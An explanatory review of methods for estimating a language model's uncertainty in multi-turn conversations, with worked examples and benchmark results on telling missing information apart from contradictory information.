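# Measuring uncertainty in multi-turn conversations with language models

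## How uncertainty in a model's answer is measured

Uncertainty estimation, often called uncertainty quantification, assigns a number to a language model's answer that indicates how far a reader should rely on it. Models' answers tend to read fluently whether they are right or wrong. With a usable score, a system can withhold a doubtful answer, look the matter up, pass the question to a person, or ask the user what they meant.

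Most measures of uncertainty come from work on single questions, and the measures for conversations reuse a fairly small set of tools from that work. People usually use chat assistants in a back-and-forth, adding details or changing their minds after they read a reply. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and the history is everything said before the reply being measured. Over several turns, a model can become uncertain because the user has told it too little or because statements in the conversation conflict.

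### From the history to a distribution over answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it, and the step repeats. Some rules pick the most probable token every time, while others draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same question can produce different answers. In a conversation the input is the whole history, so a remark in the second turn can change the probabilities in the ninth, even if the question asked there is the same.

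*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty, U(x), is how widely the possible answers to an input x spread. Confidence, C(x, y), is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a particular answer y is to be correct. Suppose a user asks where a meeting takes place, and the model's probabilities are 0.6 for Oslo, 0.3 for Bergen and 0.1 for Tromsø. The question has a single uncertainty, but each answer has its own confidence, which is 0.6 for "Oslo" and 0.1 for "Tromsø" if one takes the probabilities at face value.

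Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. In the standard account, given in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a prompt has several equally valid answers, and further training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having had too little training on the subject, and more data or a reference text can reduce it. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) questions how well this division fits language.

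### Measures from token probabilities

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. A token with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits; a certain token has a surprisal of 0. Entropy, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948, is the average surprisal over all outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Token entropy applies this formula to the distribution over next tokens. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. To score a whole answer, researchers average the entropy over its tokens or take the highest value. Fomicheva and colleagues used such averages in 2020 to judge machine translations without a reference text. The formula does not account for meaning, so an even split between "big" and "large" gives 1 bit, the same as an even split between "alive" and "dead".

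Sequence likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the product of those probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, while two tokens at 0.5 give 0.25, so the longer answer scores lower even though each of its tokens was more probable.

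Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by averaging the logarithms before converting back:

exp( (1/n) Σ ln pᵢ ), where n is the number of tokens

The twenty-token answer now scores 0.9, the two-token answer 0.5 and the three-token answer 0.71. Perplexity, also common in this literature, is one divided by this score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the score from one to get the uncertainty, which is 0.29 for the three-token answer. Averaging can hide a doubtful token. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.1 still score 0.88, though the doubtful token may be the date or name on which the answer depends. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists length bias as a fault of likelihood and token entropy even after normalisation.

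Sometimes the question is how far a distribution has moved, for instance between one turn and the next. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Jianhua Lin introduced in 1991, compares two distributions P and Q by way of their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 bit when they have no outcome in common. If a model puts all the probability on "yes" before a turn and splits it evenly between "yes" and "no" afterward, the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

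### Measures from several sampled answers

Many commercial services do not release token probabilities, but anyone can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In its simplest form, self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer being tested. Fadeeva and colleagues illustrate it with the question of who sang "Thriller". Two of five samples name Michael Jackson, so that answer has a confidence of 0.4. In their other example, all five samples wrongly give Canberra, rather than Melbourne, as the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, for a confidence of 1.0. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so an error repeated in every sample scores as high as a correct answer repeated in every sample.

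Sampling also wastes computation when answers are short. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 2,000 trivia questions. For short answers, 30 to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Fadeeva and colleagues propose beam search instead, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and so returns distinct candidates. Each candidate is then weighted by its probability. In the "Thriller" example, this method raises the confidence from 0.4 to 0.58.

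Measuring uncertainty this way requires a rule for when two answers agree. "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson" are different strings but mean the same thing. The rule usually relies on a separate model for natural-language inference (NLI), which takes an ordered pair of sentences and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. "The train leaves at noon on Tuesday" entails "The train leaves on Tuesday". In the reverse order the label is neutral, since a train on Tuesday need not leave at noon. "The train leaves on Friday" contradicts both if all three sentences describe the same single journey. The model gives each of the three possible labels a probability, with the three summing to 1, and many measures use these probabilities directly.

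Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, puts the NLI model to work in three steps. The method samples several answers, places two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of group k

For example, the four sampled answers "Michael Jackson", "M. Jackson", "Prince" and "Prince" have an entropy of 1.5 bits when counted as strings. Counted by meaning, they form two equal groups, so the semantic entropy is 1 bit. Some versions weight each group by the likelihood of its answers, which requires token probabilities. Wang and Zhang count the samples in each group instead, so they don't need those probabilities. When a task has a fixed set of options, one can compute the entropy over the options directly, without grouping. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models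 that process audio, calls this variant discrete semantic entropy.

Sorting answers into hard groups is crude when the answers only partly overlap. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) proposed scores that use the full table of pairwise entailment probabilities instead. The simplest is the degree score, which is one minus the average of the table. If five answers split into groups of three and two, with entailment probabilities of 1 within each group and 0 between them, the score is 0.48. SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul and colleagues (2023), also uses contradiction. For each sentence of an answer, it averages the probabilities that the other samples contradict that sentence. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 from four samples give the sentence an uncertainty of 0.5.

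### Asking the model about its own answer

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states when prompted. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples. The first can be read as 0.61, but the second needs a conversion table. A prompt can also ask for a probability for each of several candidate answers and for "none of the above". The reply might assign 0.62 to Paris, 0.18 to London, 0.05 to Berlin and 0.15 to none of these. Other methods use a second model to convert hedges in an ordinary answer, such as "probably", into a number. Verbalised confidence needs little computation and works on any chat service. According to Wang and Zhang, its main weakness is that the stated number may reflect a communication style the model learned in training, and it can shift with the wording of the prompt.

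P(True) asks a similar question but does not take the written reply as its result. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who introduced it, show the model a question together with the model's own proposed answer and ask whether that answer is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("true") / [p("true") + p("false")]

With 0.42 on "true" and 0.18 on "false", the result is 0.70. This does require access to token probabilities.

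### Checking a score against correct answers

Confidence scores are calibrated if, among all answers with confidence q, a fraction q are correct. For example, about eighty of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE), which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) traces to Naeini and colleagues (2015), measures how far the scores are from being calibrated. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

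Ten answers and two bins are enough to see how it works. Suppose four answers fall in the lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.30, and one of them is correct. Accuracy is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05. The other six fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.90, and three are correct, so accuracy is 0.50 and the gap 0.40. Then

ECE = (4/10 × 0.05) + (6/10 × 0.40) = 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.26

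Nearly all of the error comes from overconfidence in the upper bin. Published studies commonly use ten bins, and in a conversation one can compute the error separately for each turn.

A score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer receives a confidence of 0.7, the ECE is 0, but right and wrong answers have the same score. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. If two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.3 and two right ones have 0.2 and 0.5, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC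 depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits measures such as semantic entropy that do not run from 0 to 1.

### How the measures compare on single questions

Three benchmarks from 2026 tested most of these measures. Goloburda and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 on 539 single-answer factual questions. They report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 matches a perfect ordering. Ou and colleagues worked mostly with small open-weight models, and the table shows their result for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Wang and Zhang tested methods that need only text on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of three datasets. The columns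 use different questions and models, so comparisons are mainly meaningful within a column.

| Measure | Goloburda and colleagues, PRR | Ou and colleagues, AUROC | Wang and Zhang, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.58 | 0.68 | – |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.56 | 0.71 | – |
| Mean token entropy | 0.59 | 0.69 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Degree score | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
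| Verbalised confidence | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | – | 0.65 | – |

On well-specified questions with short answers, sampling takes more computation but performs little better than mean token entropy, which needs a single pass. Verbalised confidence is less consistent across models. Its PRR averages 0.61 in the first column, but it is 0.86 for GPT-4.1, 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B, and barely better than chance for Qwen3-1.7B. A poor result for verbalised confidence in a small model is therefore weak evidence about how well it works in a large one.

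How well a measure works also depends on the type of task. When Qwen3-1.7B had to answer grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its working, fourteen of the sixteen measures that Ou and colleagues tried scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance. These figures are rough because the model solved so few of the problems. Answer length matters too. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that token entropy nearly matches the best single method on short answers, while P(True) leads on sentence-length answers.

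Wang and Zhang sampled five answers, asked for verbalised confidence with each, and averaged the confidence across answers with the same meaning. Compared with using a single answer, this raised the mean AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81 and cut the mean ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. Single-answer confidence can be very poorly calibrated. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts at once, Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time with an ECE of 0.64, so its average stated confidence must have been around 0.9. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.12 on the same set.

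One of Wang and Zhang's three datasets, CoQA, consists of questions that follow on from one another in a conversation. Most methods separated right from wrong answers less well on CoQA than on the other two datasets. Semantic entropy, for example, had an average AUROC of 0.73 across the four models on CoQA, compared with 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on HotpotQA. The models were more accurate on CoQA than on either other dataset, so low accuracy does not explain the difference. Wang and Zhang suggest, but have not tested, that the longer conversational context adds uncertainty that methods comparing answers with one another do not fully capture.

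## Missing information and contradictory information

A user asks for a train from Oslo to Bergen without giving a day. The request is underspecified because trains on every day of the week fit it. Another user says early in a conversation that their train has to arrive by noon on Friday, and later that it can't leave until Friday afternoon. These statements conflict because no train fits both. A model may be unsure what to answer in either case, but the first user can help by adding a day, while the second has to give up one of the two requirements.

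### Too many readings or none

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) formally defines missing and contradictory information in programming requests. R is the list of requirements in a request, H is the set of programs that satisfy all of them, and H* is the set of programs the user would accept.

- A request is ambiguous if H contains programs outside H*.
- A request is incomplete if adding a missing requirement would shrink H to H*. Every incomplete request is therefore also ambiguous.
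- A request is inconsistent if H is empty.

One example asks for a function that increments the elements of a list "by a number". The request doesn't give the number, so many different programs fit. In another version, the description asks for an increment of 1, but the sample output for 1, 2, 3 is 3, 4, 5, so no program can match both.

The same test works for a conversation if one counts the readings that fit everything said so far. The history is underspecified if more than one reading fits, and it contains a conflict if none does. Unless someone withdraws a statement, a new one can't increase the number of readings. A revision replaces the earlier statement with the new one, so at least one reading can remain even if the two conflict.

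Labeling a conversation as underspecified turn by turn requires deciding how much detail is enough. In the conversations built for *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), each user message reveals one more detail of a task, and the history counts as underspecified until the user has given every detail in a predefined set. Eight people checked the conversations and found that some sets included details that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so those histories were labeled "underspecified" for too long.

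### The answer as a sum over tasks

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, express the effect of an unclear request on the model's output. If t is a task the user may have in mind, x the history and y the output, then

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) P(t | x)

(The integral becomes a sum when one can list the tasks.) Suppose a user pastes in a Norwegian email and writes nothing else. The model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the user wanting a translation, 0.3 to a summary and 0.2 to a draft reply. If the model has exactly one response for each task, the entropy of its output is 1.49 bits, all of it due to uncertainty about the task.

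Kirchhof and colleagues call this task underspecification. Their second kind, context underspecification, arises when the task is clear but an input is missing. Their example is the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. The sum also covers this case if t stands for a complete reading of the question, including the country. More training would not remove either kind, because the missing information is in the user's head or elsewhere outside the model. A user can usually say which task they meant, but they may not know the missing fact.

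If the model treats every statement in a conflicting history as certainly true, every reading has zero weight and P(t | x) is undefined. In practice people misspeak, so each reading keeps a little weight, and rescaling makes the weights sum to 1. After rescaling, three readings that each fit the history badly look the same as three that each fit perfectly.

### The Tuesday and Thursday example

For example, a meeting is equally likely to be on Tuesday or Thursday. Each statement the user makes about the day is right with probability 0.9, and errors are independent. The user first says "Tuesday" and later "Thursday".

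| Stage | P(Tuesday) | P(Thursday) | Entropy | Surprisal of the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing said | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | – |
| After "Tuesday" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| After "Thursday", as a conflict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 2.47 bits |
| After "Thursday", as a revision | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | depends on how common changes are |

When the two statements conflict, Tuesday has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, since the second statement must be wrong if Tuesday is correct, and Thursday has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, since the first must be wrong if Thursday is correct. The weights are equal, so the entropy returns to 1 bit, its value before the user said anything. Entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish missing information from contradictory information.

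The two weights sum to 0.18, which is the probability that the user would say "Thursday" after having said "Tuesday", and corresponds to a surprisal of 2.47 bits. As an opening message, "Thursday" would have had a probability of 0.5 and a surprisal of 1 bit. The lower probability is a sign that something is wrong, but rescaling the weights discards it.

Entropy can also be low when the user's statements conflict. If the user had said "Tuesday" twice before saying "Thursday", the probability of Tuesday would be 0.9 and the entropy 0.47 bits, the same as after a single "Tuesday".

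Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, met this problem in probabilistic networks for tasks such as medical diagnosis. They observed that updated probabilities do not reveal a conflict, and proposed a separate measure for two findings a and b:

conf(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a) P(b) / P(a, b) ]

The value is positive when the findings occur together less often than they would if they were independent. For "Tuesday" and "Thursday" it is log₂(0.25 / 0.09) = 1.47 bits, which equals the surprisal of "Thursday" after "Tuesday" minus its surprisal as an opening message. If the user had said "Tuesday" twice, the value would be −0.71 bits.

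The subtraction matters because a long or oddly worded message has a high surprisal even if it contradicts nothing. *Conflict and Surprise* (2013) makes the general point that any particular combination of many observations is improbable, so a low probability is informative only when compared with the probabilities of other combinations that might have occurred.

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on part of a network for diagnosing muscle disease. They entered findings that the network's builder had supplied as normal, and the measure was 23.3 bits. The builder then noticed that he had given one value as 200 microvolts when it should have been 540. With the correct value, the measure fell to −1.5 bits.

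They also warn that a rare but genuine case can look like a conflict. Under their test, a hypothesis can explain away a conflict if the findings raise the hypothesis's log-probability by more bits than the conflict measure. In a conversation, the obvious hypothesis is that the later message revises the earlier one. Suppose the meeting has a 0.1 probability of switching to the other day between the two messages. The conflict measure is then 1.03 bits, and the findings raise the probability of a switch from 0.1 to 0.34, a gain of 1.75 bits. A revision can therefore explain the conflict, although an error in one of the messages is still more likely. A phrase such as "it's been moved" would confirm the revision, and some software checks for such cues.

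### Counting evidence as well as probability

Another way to separate the two cases is to record how much evidence supports a probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) does this for a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. One example sentence calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price, and another is about deep learning. A well-calibrated classifier gives both sentences probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, even though the first contains evidence for both labels and the second for neither.

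Their method has the classifier output an amount of evidence for each label. With two labels and evidence e₁ and e₂, the total strength is S = e₁ + e₂ + 2, and the belief in each label is its evidence divided by S. Lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, is 2/S. Conflicting evidence is called dissonance, and with two labels its formula simplifies to twice the smaller belief. In their example, the mixed review has evidence of 49 on each side, so its vacuity is 0.02 and its dissonance is 0.98. The sentence about deep learning has no evidence on either side, so its vacuity is 1 and its dissonance is 0.

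The review *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024) likewise lists incomplete knowledge and contradicting knowledge as separate sources of uncertainty in language models. But a language model normally outputs only probabilities, so Hu and Khan's approach needs extra training. They designed that training to detect text from outside the classifier's subject, and this detection relies on vacuity. Dissonance is also broader than conflict as defined for a conversation, since a restaurant can be both bad and acceptable for the price.

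Missing information doesn't always make a model's answers vary widely. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) compared a model's answers with and without the accompanying context in 400 cases. Without the context, the answers varied in 175 of the cases that the model had answered correctly with it. In another 41, about 10% of the total, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, so the entropy was near zero and a measure based on it would miss these errors.

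### What requests leave out

Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "underspecification". *QuestBench* (2025) reserves it for problems with a missing value. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many remain. The wording is clear, but nobody can solve y = x₀ − 1 without knowing x₀, the number she started with. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) also distinguishes missing information from ambiguous wording. A model can notice the competing readings in an ambiguous question, but nothing in the text marks a missing fact, so the model can fill the gap with a typical value and answer confidently.

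*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the word for both and divides underspecified questions into four types. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers long tasks for agents, which are models that take many steps with software tools. It also identifies four types, based on what information was missing when agents failed.

| Source | What is open | Example |
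|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A necessary component | "What's the capital?" (of which country?) |
| Huang and colleagues | A word or reference | When the Giants last reached the playoffs (football or baseball?) |
| Huang and colleagues | A perspective or level of detail | When the First World War broke out (politically or militarily?) |
| Huang and colleagues | A standard or preference | The best smartwatches of 2023 (best by what standard?) |
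| Pu and colleagues | The goal | "Write the summary." (for whom, and how long?) |
| Pu and colleagues | A constraint | "List top customers." (by revenue or by number of orders?) |
| Pu and colleagues | An input | "Use the latest dataset." (which one, and where is it?) |
| Pu and colleagues | The context | "Send the report to the team." (which team?) |

Underspecified questions are common even in the datasets researchers use to test models. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, sort questions from four datasets. It labelled 16% of TriviaQA and 53% of FRAMES as underspecified, with the other two datasets in between. These shares are rough, since its labels matched existing ones only 71 to 77% of the time. They also depend on how underspecification is defined. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 count that found ambiguity in 56% of test questions from Natural Questions,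 a set of Google searches. That count applied a stricter standard of clarity than Huang and colleagues did, since its annotators listed every plausible answer they could find on Wikipedia.

Rewriting the unclear questions from Natural Questions raised GPT-4o's score for overlap with the reference answer from 37% to 57%. The model that rewrote the questions could see the correct answers, so this gain is an upper bound.

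Whether anyone notices missing information also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed parts of agents' instructions or made them vague, then compared the results with those from full instructions. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the original constraints fell by 73 points. A user who sees a finished task may have no reason to suspect that a constraint was missing.

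Pu and colleagues classify gaps in the information given for a task by what happens when agents attempt it several times. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the attempts end differently and at least one succeeds, and benign if the agent reliably infers the missing detail. A divergent gap should make sampled answers vary, while a benign gap causes no variation and doesn't require a clarifying question.

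Taxonomies written for conversations are broader still. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has five categories, which range from the wording of a single message to the interaction between the two parties. *CLAMBER* (2024) classifies contradiction as a type of ambiguity. Its contradictory items pair an instruction with examples that no single interpretation fits, so they are inconsistent by the definitions of Wu and colleagues. A score for detecting "ambiguity" on such a benchmark combines results for missing and contradictory information.

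### Who contradicts whom

Conflicts in a conversation differ in who made the two statements, and this affects who can settle them.

Users can contradict themselves, as in the Tuesday and Thursday example. They normally know their own plans best, so a short question can resolve the contradiction. The model can also ask when two documents the user has pasted in contradict each other, but the user may not know which one is right.

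The user and the model can also contradict each other. When a user disputes the model's earlier answer, how much weight the challenge deserves depends on the subject. If the model has said that the user's meeting is on Tuesday and the user says it is on Thursday, the user probably knows better. If the model has said that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the user says it is Sydney, the model should check the fact and explain, since asking the user which statement is correct would not help. If the model departs from what the user said, for instance by drafting an invitation for Wednesday after the user asked for Tuesday, it should correct the draft without asking anything.

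Finally, the model can contradict itself, for example by giving a museum's closing time as five o'clock in one turn and six o'clock in another. The user usually did not cause this conflict and may be unable to resolve it. The model needs to look up the time and say which of its earlier statements was wrong.

### Asking for a fact and pointing out a clash

If a fact is missing, the model should ask for it or state what it is assuming. If two statements contradict each other, the model should repeat both and ask which is correct. Asking only "Which day is the meeting?" would get an answer in either case, but it wouldn't alert the user that they had given two different days. If they had already booked a room for the wrong day, they might not think to change it.

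*RefusalBench* (2025) scores models on whether they can distinguish missing information from contradictory information. A model is given a short text and a question that the text cannot answer, and it must refuse with the code for the correct reason. When a text says that a toy is safe for toddlers and also that it is not safe for children under three, the correct code is for a contradiction. When a text says only that a woman left for the airport after packing her bags, and the question is when she left, the correct code is for missing information. A model that refuses both questions but uses the wrong codes has detected a problem in each case and misidentified it.

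In practice, models often answer underspecified requests without noting the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied agents that search for sources and write up an answer, and found that this was every agent's most common response, ahead of answering with stated assumptions and asking. Some of the gaps may have been mild enough to guess, but answer quality fell for many of the requests. Users may not catch the error. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a 2015 finding that people in conversation stop to fix a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and a 2016 finding that they do so less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. Both findings predate current chat assistants.

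When a conversation history contains many statements, the first step is to find the ones that conflict. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes a method for probabilistic networks that withdraws a group of findings, recomputes the conflict measure for the rest, and checks whether the conflict disappears. With only two statements, withdrawing either one removes the conflict, so the method cannot show which is wrong.

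Many real cases involve both missing and contradictory information. A user may give two different days for a meeting and no time, so the model has to ask about both the day and the time. An apparent contradiction can also come from a missing detail. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Thursday" can both be true if there are two meetings and the user hasn't said which one each sentence is about. A good question allows for either explanation: "You mentioned Tuesday and Thursday. Has the meeting moved, or are there two?"

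The set definitions are also limited in mixed cases. If no program satisfies every requirement, H is empty, so it cannot contain programs the user doesn't want. A request with both faults therefore counts only as inconsistent. To capture both faults, one has to apply the definitions separately to each part of the request, such as the day and the time.

### Measurements of both kinds side by side

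Wu and colleagues also measured how models respond to each kind of problem. They used versions of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, in which each description had one or two added faults, and counted how often a model asked a question instead of writing code. ClarifyCoder is a version of DeepSeek Coder trained further on about 30,000 faulty requests paired with suitable questions. CodeQwen1.5 Chat, a fifth model, never asked a question.

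| Fault in the request | CodeLlama 13B | DeepSeek Chat 7B | DeepSeek Coder 7B | ClarifyCoder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 2% | 24% | 15% | 63% |
| Incomplete | 7% | 46% | 51% | 76% |
| Inconsistent | 0% | 12% | 2% | 49% |
| Ambiguous and incomplete | 16% | 46% | 57% | 80% |
| Ambiguous and inconsistent | 2% | 22% | 17% | 63% |
| Inconsistent and incomplete | 6% | 35% | 6% | 56% |

All four models asked least often about requests that were only inconsistent. Adding an inconsistency to an incomplete request also made questions less common. DeepSeek Coder asked about 51% of incomplete requests, but only 6% of those that were also inconsistent. Judging by its percentages, the last row seems to cover only 34 tasks, so the size of this drop is uncertain. Perhaps the contradictory statement sometimes supplies the missing information, and the model then treats the request as complete.

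Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) reach a different result in *When Prompts Go Wrong*. They define ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete descriptions much as Wu and colleagues do, but they prompted seven models to classify the fault in each description. Apart from the DeepSeek models, the models identified contradictions best and ambiguity worst. Performance was modest overall, and the best model, GPT-4, reached a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and true categories on HumanEval, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models may be able to recognise a contradiction when told to look for a fault, yet fail to raise it when asked only for code. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek Coder is the only model that both studies tested at a similar size, and the DeepSeek models showed no clear order across fault types in Larbi and colleagues' study.

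The studies' results also differ on how much contradictions reduce the share of tasks solved. Larbi and colleagues found that the share of HumanEval tasks the small DeepSeek Coder solved fell from 76% to 53% when descriptions were incomplete and to 9% when they were contradictory. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek Coder solved 67% of tasks with inconsistent descriptions and 32% of tasks with incomplete ones. Their model could try again after asking a question, but it asked so rarely that this can hardly explain the difference between the studies.

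The more likely explanation is how each team wrote its contradictions. Both teams scored the code with tests for the original task, so a model passes if it follows the original statement and ignores the one that contradicts it. The pass rate therefore mostly measures which statement the model followed, rather than whether it noticed the conflict.

*VCSearch* (2024) introduces a benchmark of math problems with missing or contradictory conditions. It reports a trade-off between solving well-posed problems and recognising faulty ones. To address this, it proposes translating each problem into formal constraints and checking them with a solver, which is close to testing directly whether H is empty. This method rejects problems that don't translate well, including some well-posed ones.

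These three studies cover single requests and measure answers, questions or labels. They do not test whether an uncertainty score computed during a conversation differs between missing and contradictory information.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a conversation

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic loses its meaning in a conversation, which would make it a poor way to separate missing information from contradictory information. At any fixed moment, the conversation history x leaves some uncertainty about the answer that no better model could remove, which makes it aleatoric. But the model could reduce that uncertainty by asking a question in the next turn, which makes it epistemic. They draw on work in engineering by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who held that the label depends on which uncertainties the modeller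 intends to reduce. On that view, uncertainty in a chat is epistemic while the model can still be expected to ask questions, and aleatoric once it stops.

Their numerical evidence concerns a common way of calculating the two. It uses several models trained for the same task:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between the models

The first term is supposed to be aleatoric and the second epistemic. If two models both give "yes" and "no" equal probability, the total is 1 bit, all aleatoric. If one is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the total is again 1 bit, but all epistemic. The terms are separate in principle. But Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which inputs with a high estimate of one usually had a high estimate of the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

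The correlations are good evidence that the estimates fail to separate the two in practice, at least for the kind of task tested. But the example Kirchhof and colleagues plot uses image classifiers, which have no user to question and no conversation history, so the correlations do not test the argument about conversations. That argument rests on reasoning alone.

That reasoning shows only that the labels are relative, not that they are meaningless. Researchers can specify which actions are available, such as asking the user, consulting a reference or training the model further, and then say which uncertainty each would reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues partly concede this in their own counter-position, accepting that the terms remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next, and that they convey the rough intention behind a method. They ask researchers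 who use the terms to define them and say what the estimate is for. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) still calls uncertainty from ambiguous requests aleatoric, though it proposes estimating it from possible interpretations instead of from answers.

Even a perfect split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would not separate missing information from contradictory information. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) notes that vacuity (missing evidence) and dissonance (conflicting evidence) can both count as epistemic, because more evidence reduces either one. In the Tuesday and Thursday example, the entropy is 1 bit before the user says anything and 1 bit after the two statements contradict each other. A reliable answer to one question would remove the uncertainty in both cases, so both are epistemic if the model may ask that question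 and aleatoric if it may not.

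## Comparing answers across possible clarifications

If a request has several possible readings, one can write out each reading, have the model answer it, and compare the answers. Input clarification ensembling, the main method that does this, measures the difference between the answers in bits. It needs far more computation than scores that only sample answers to the original request. However, those scores detect ambiguity only when the sampled answers vary, so they can miss it if the model interprets the request the same way every time.

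### Consistent answers to ambiguous questions

The benchmark by Goloburda and colleagues contains two rewritten versions of each of its 539 single-answer questions. One version asks for any one of several correct answers, for example "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The other omits a necessary detail, for example by replacing a region's name with "that region". GPT-5 drafted the rewrites, and graduate students checked and corrected them. The table shows the average prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) across the five models.

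| Measure | Clear questions | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Degree score | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

PRR fell for all sixteen uncertainty scores in the benchmark in both settings, but for opposite reasons. When a question has N equally good answers, a well-informed model gives each a probability of about 1/N. Each answer then has a surprisal of about log₂ N bits, so correct answers look doubtful. On ambiguous questions, the uncertainty scores are too low. In the distributions plotted for Gemma 3 12B, answers to ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear ones. A system that withholds the most uncertain answers would therefore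 catch ordinary mistakes first and let guesses at ambiguous questions through. The evidence for this ordering comes from one model, whereas the fall in PRR is an average over five.

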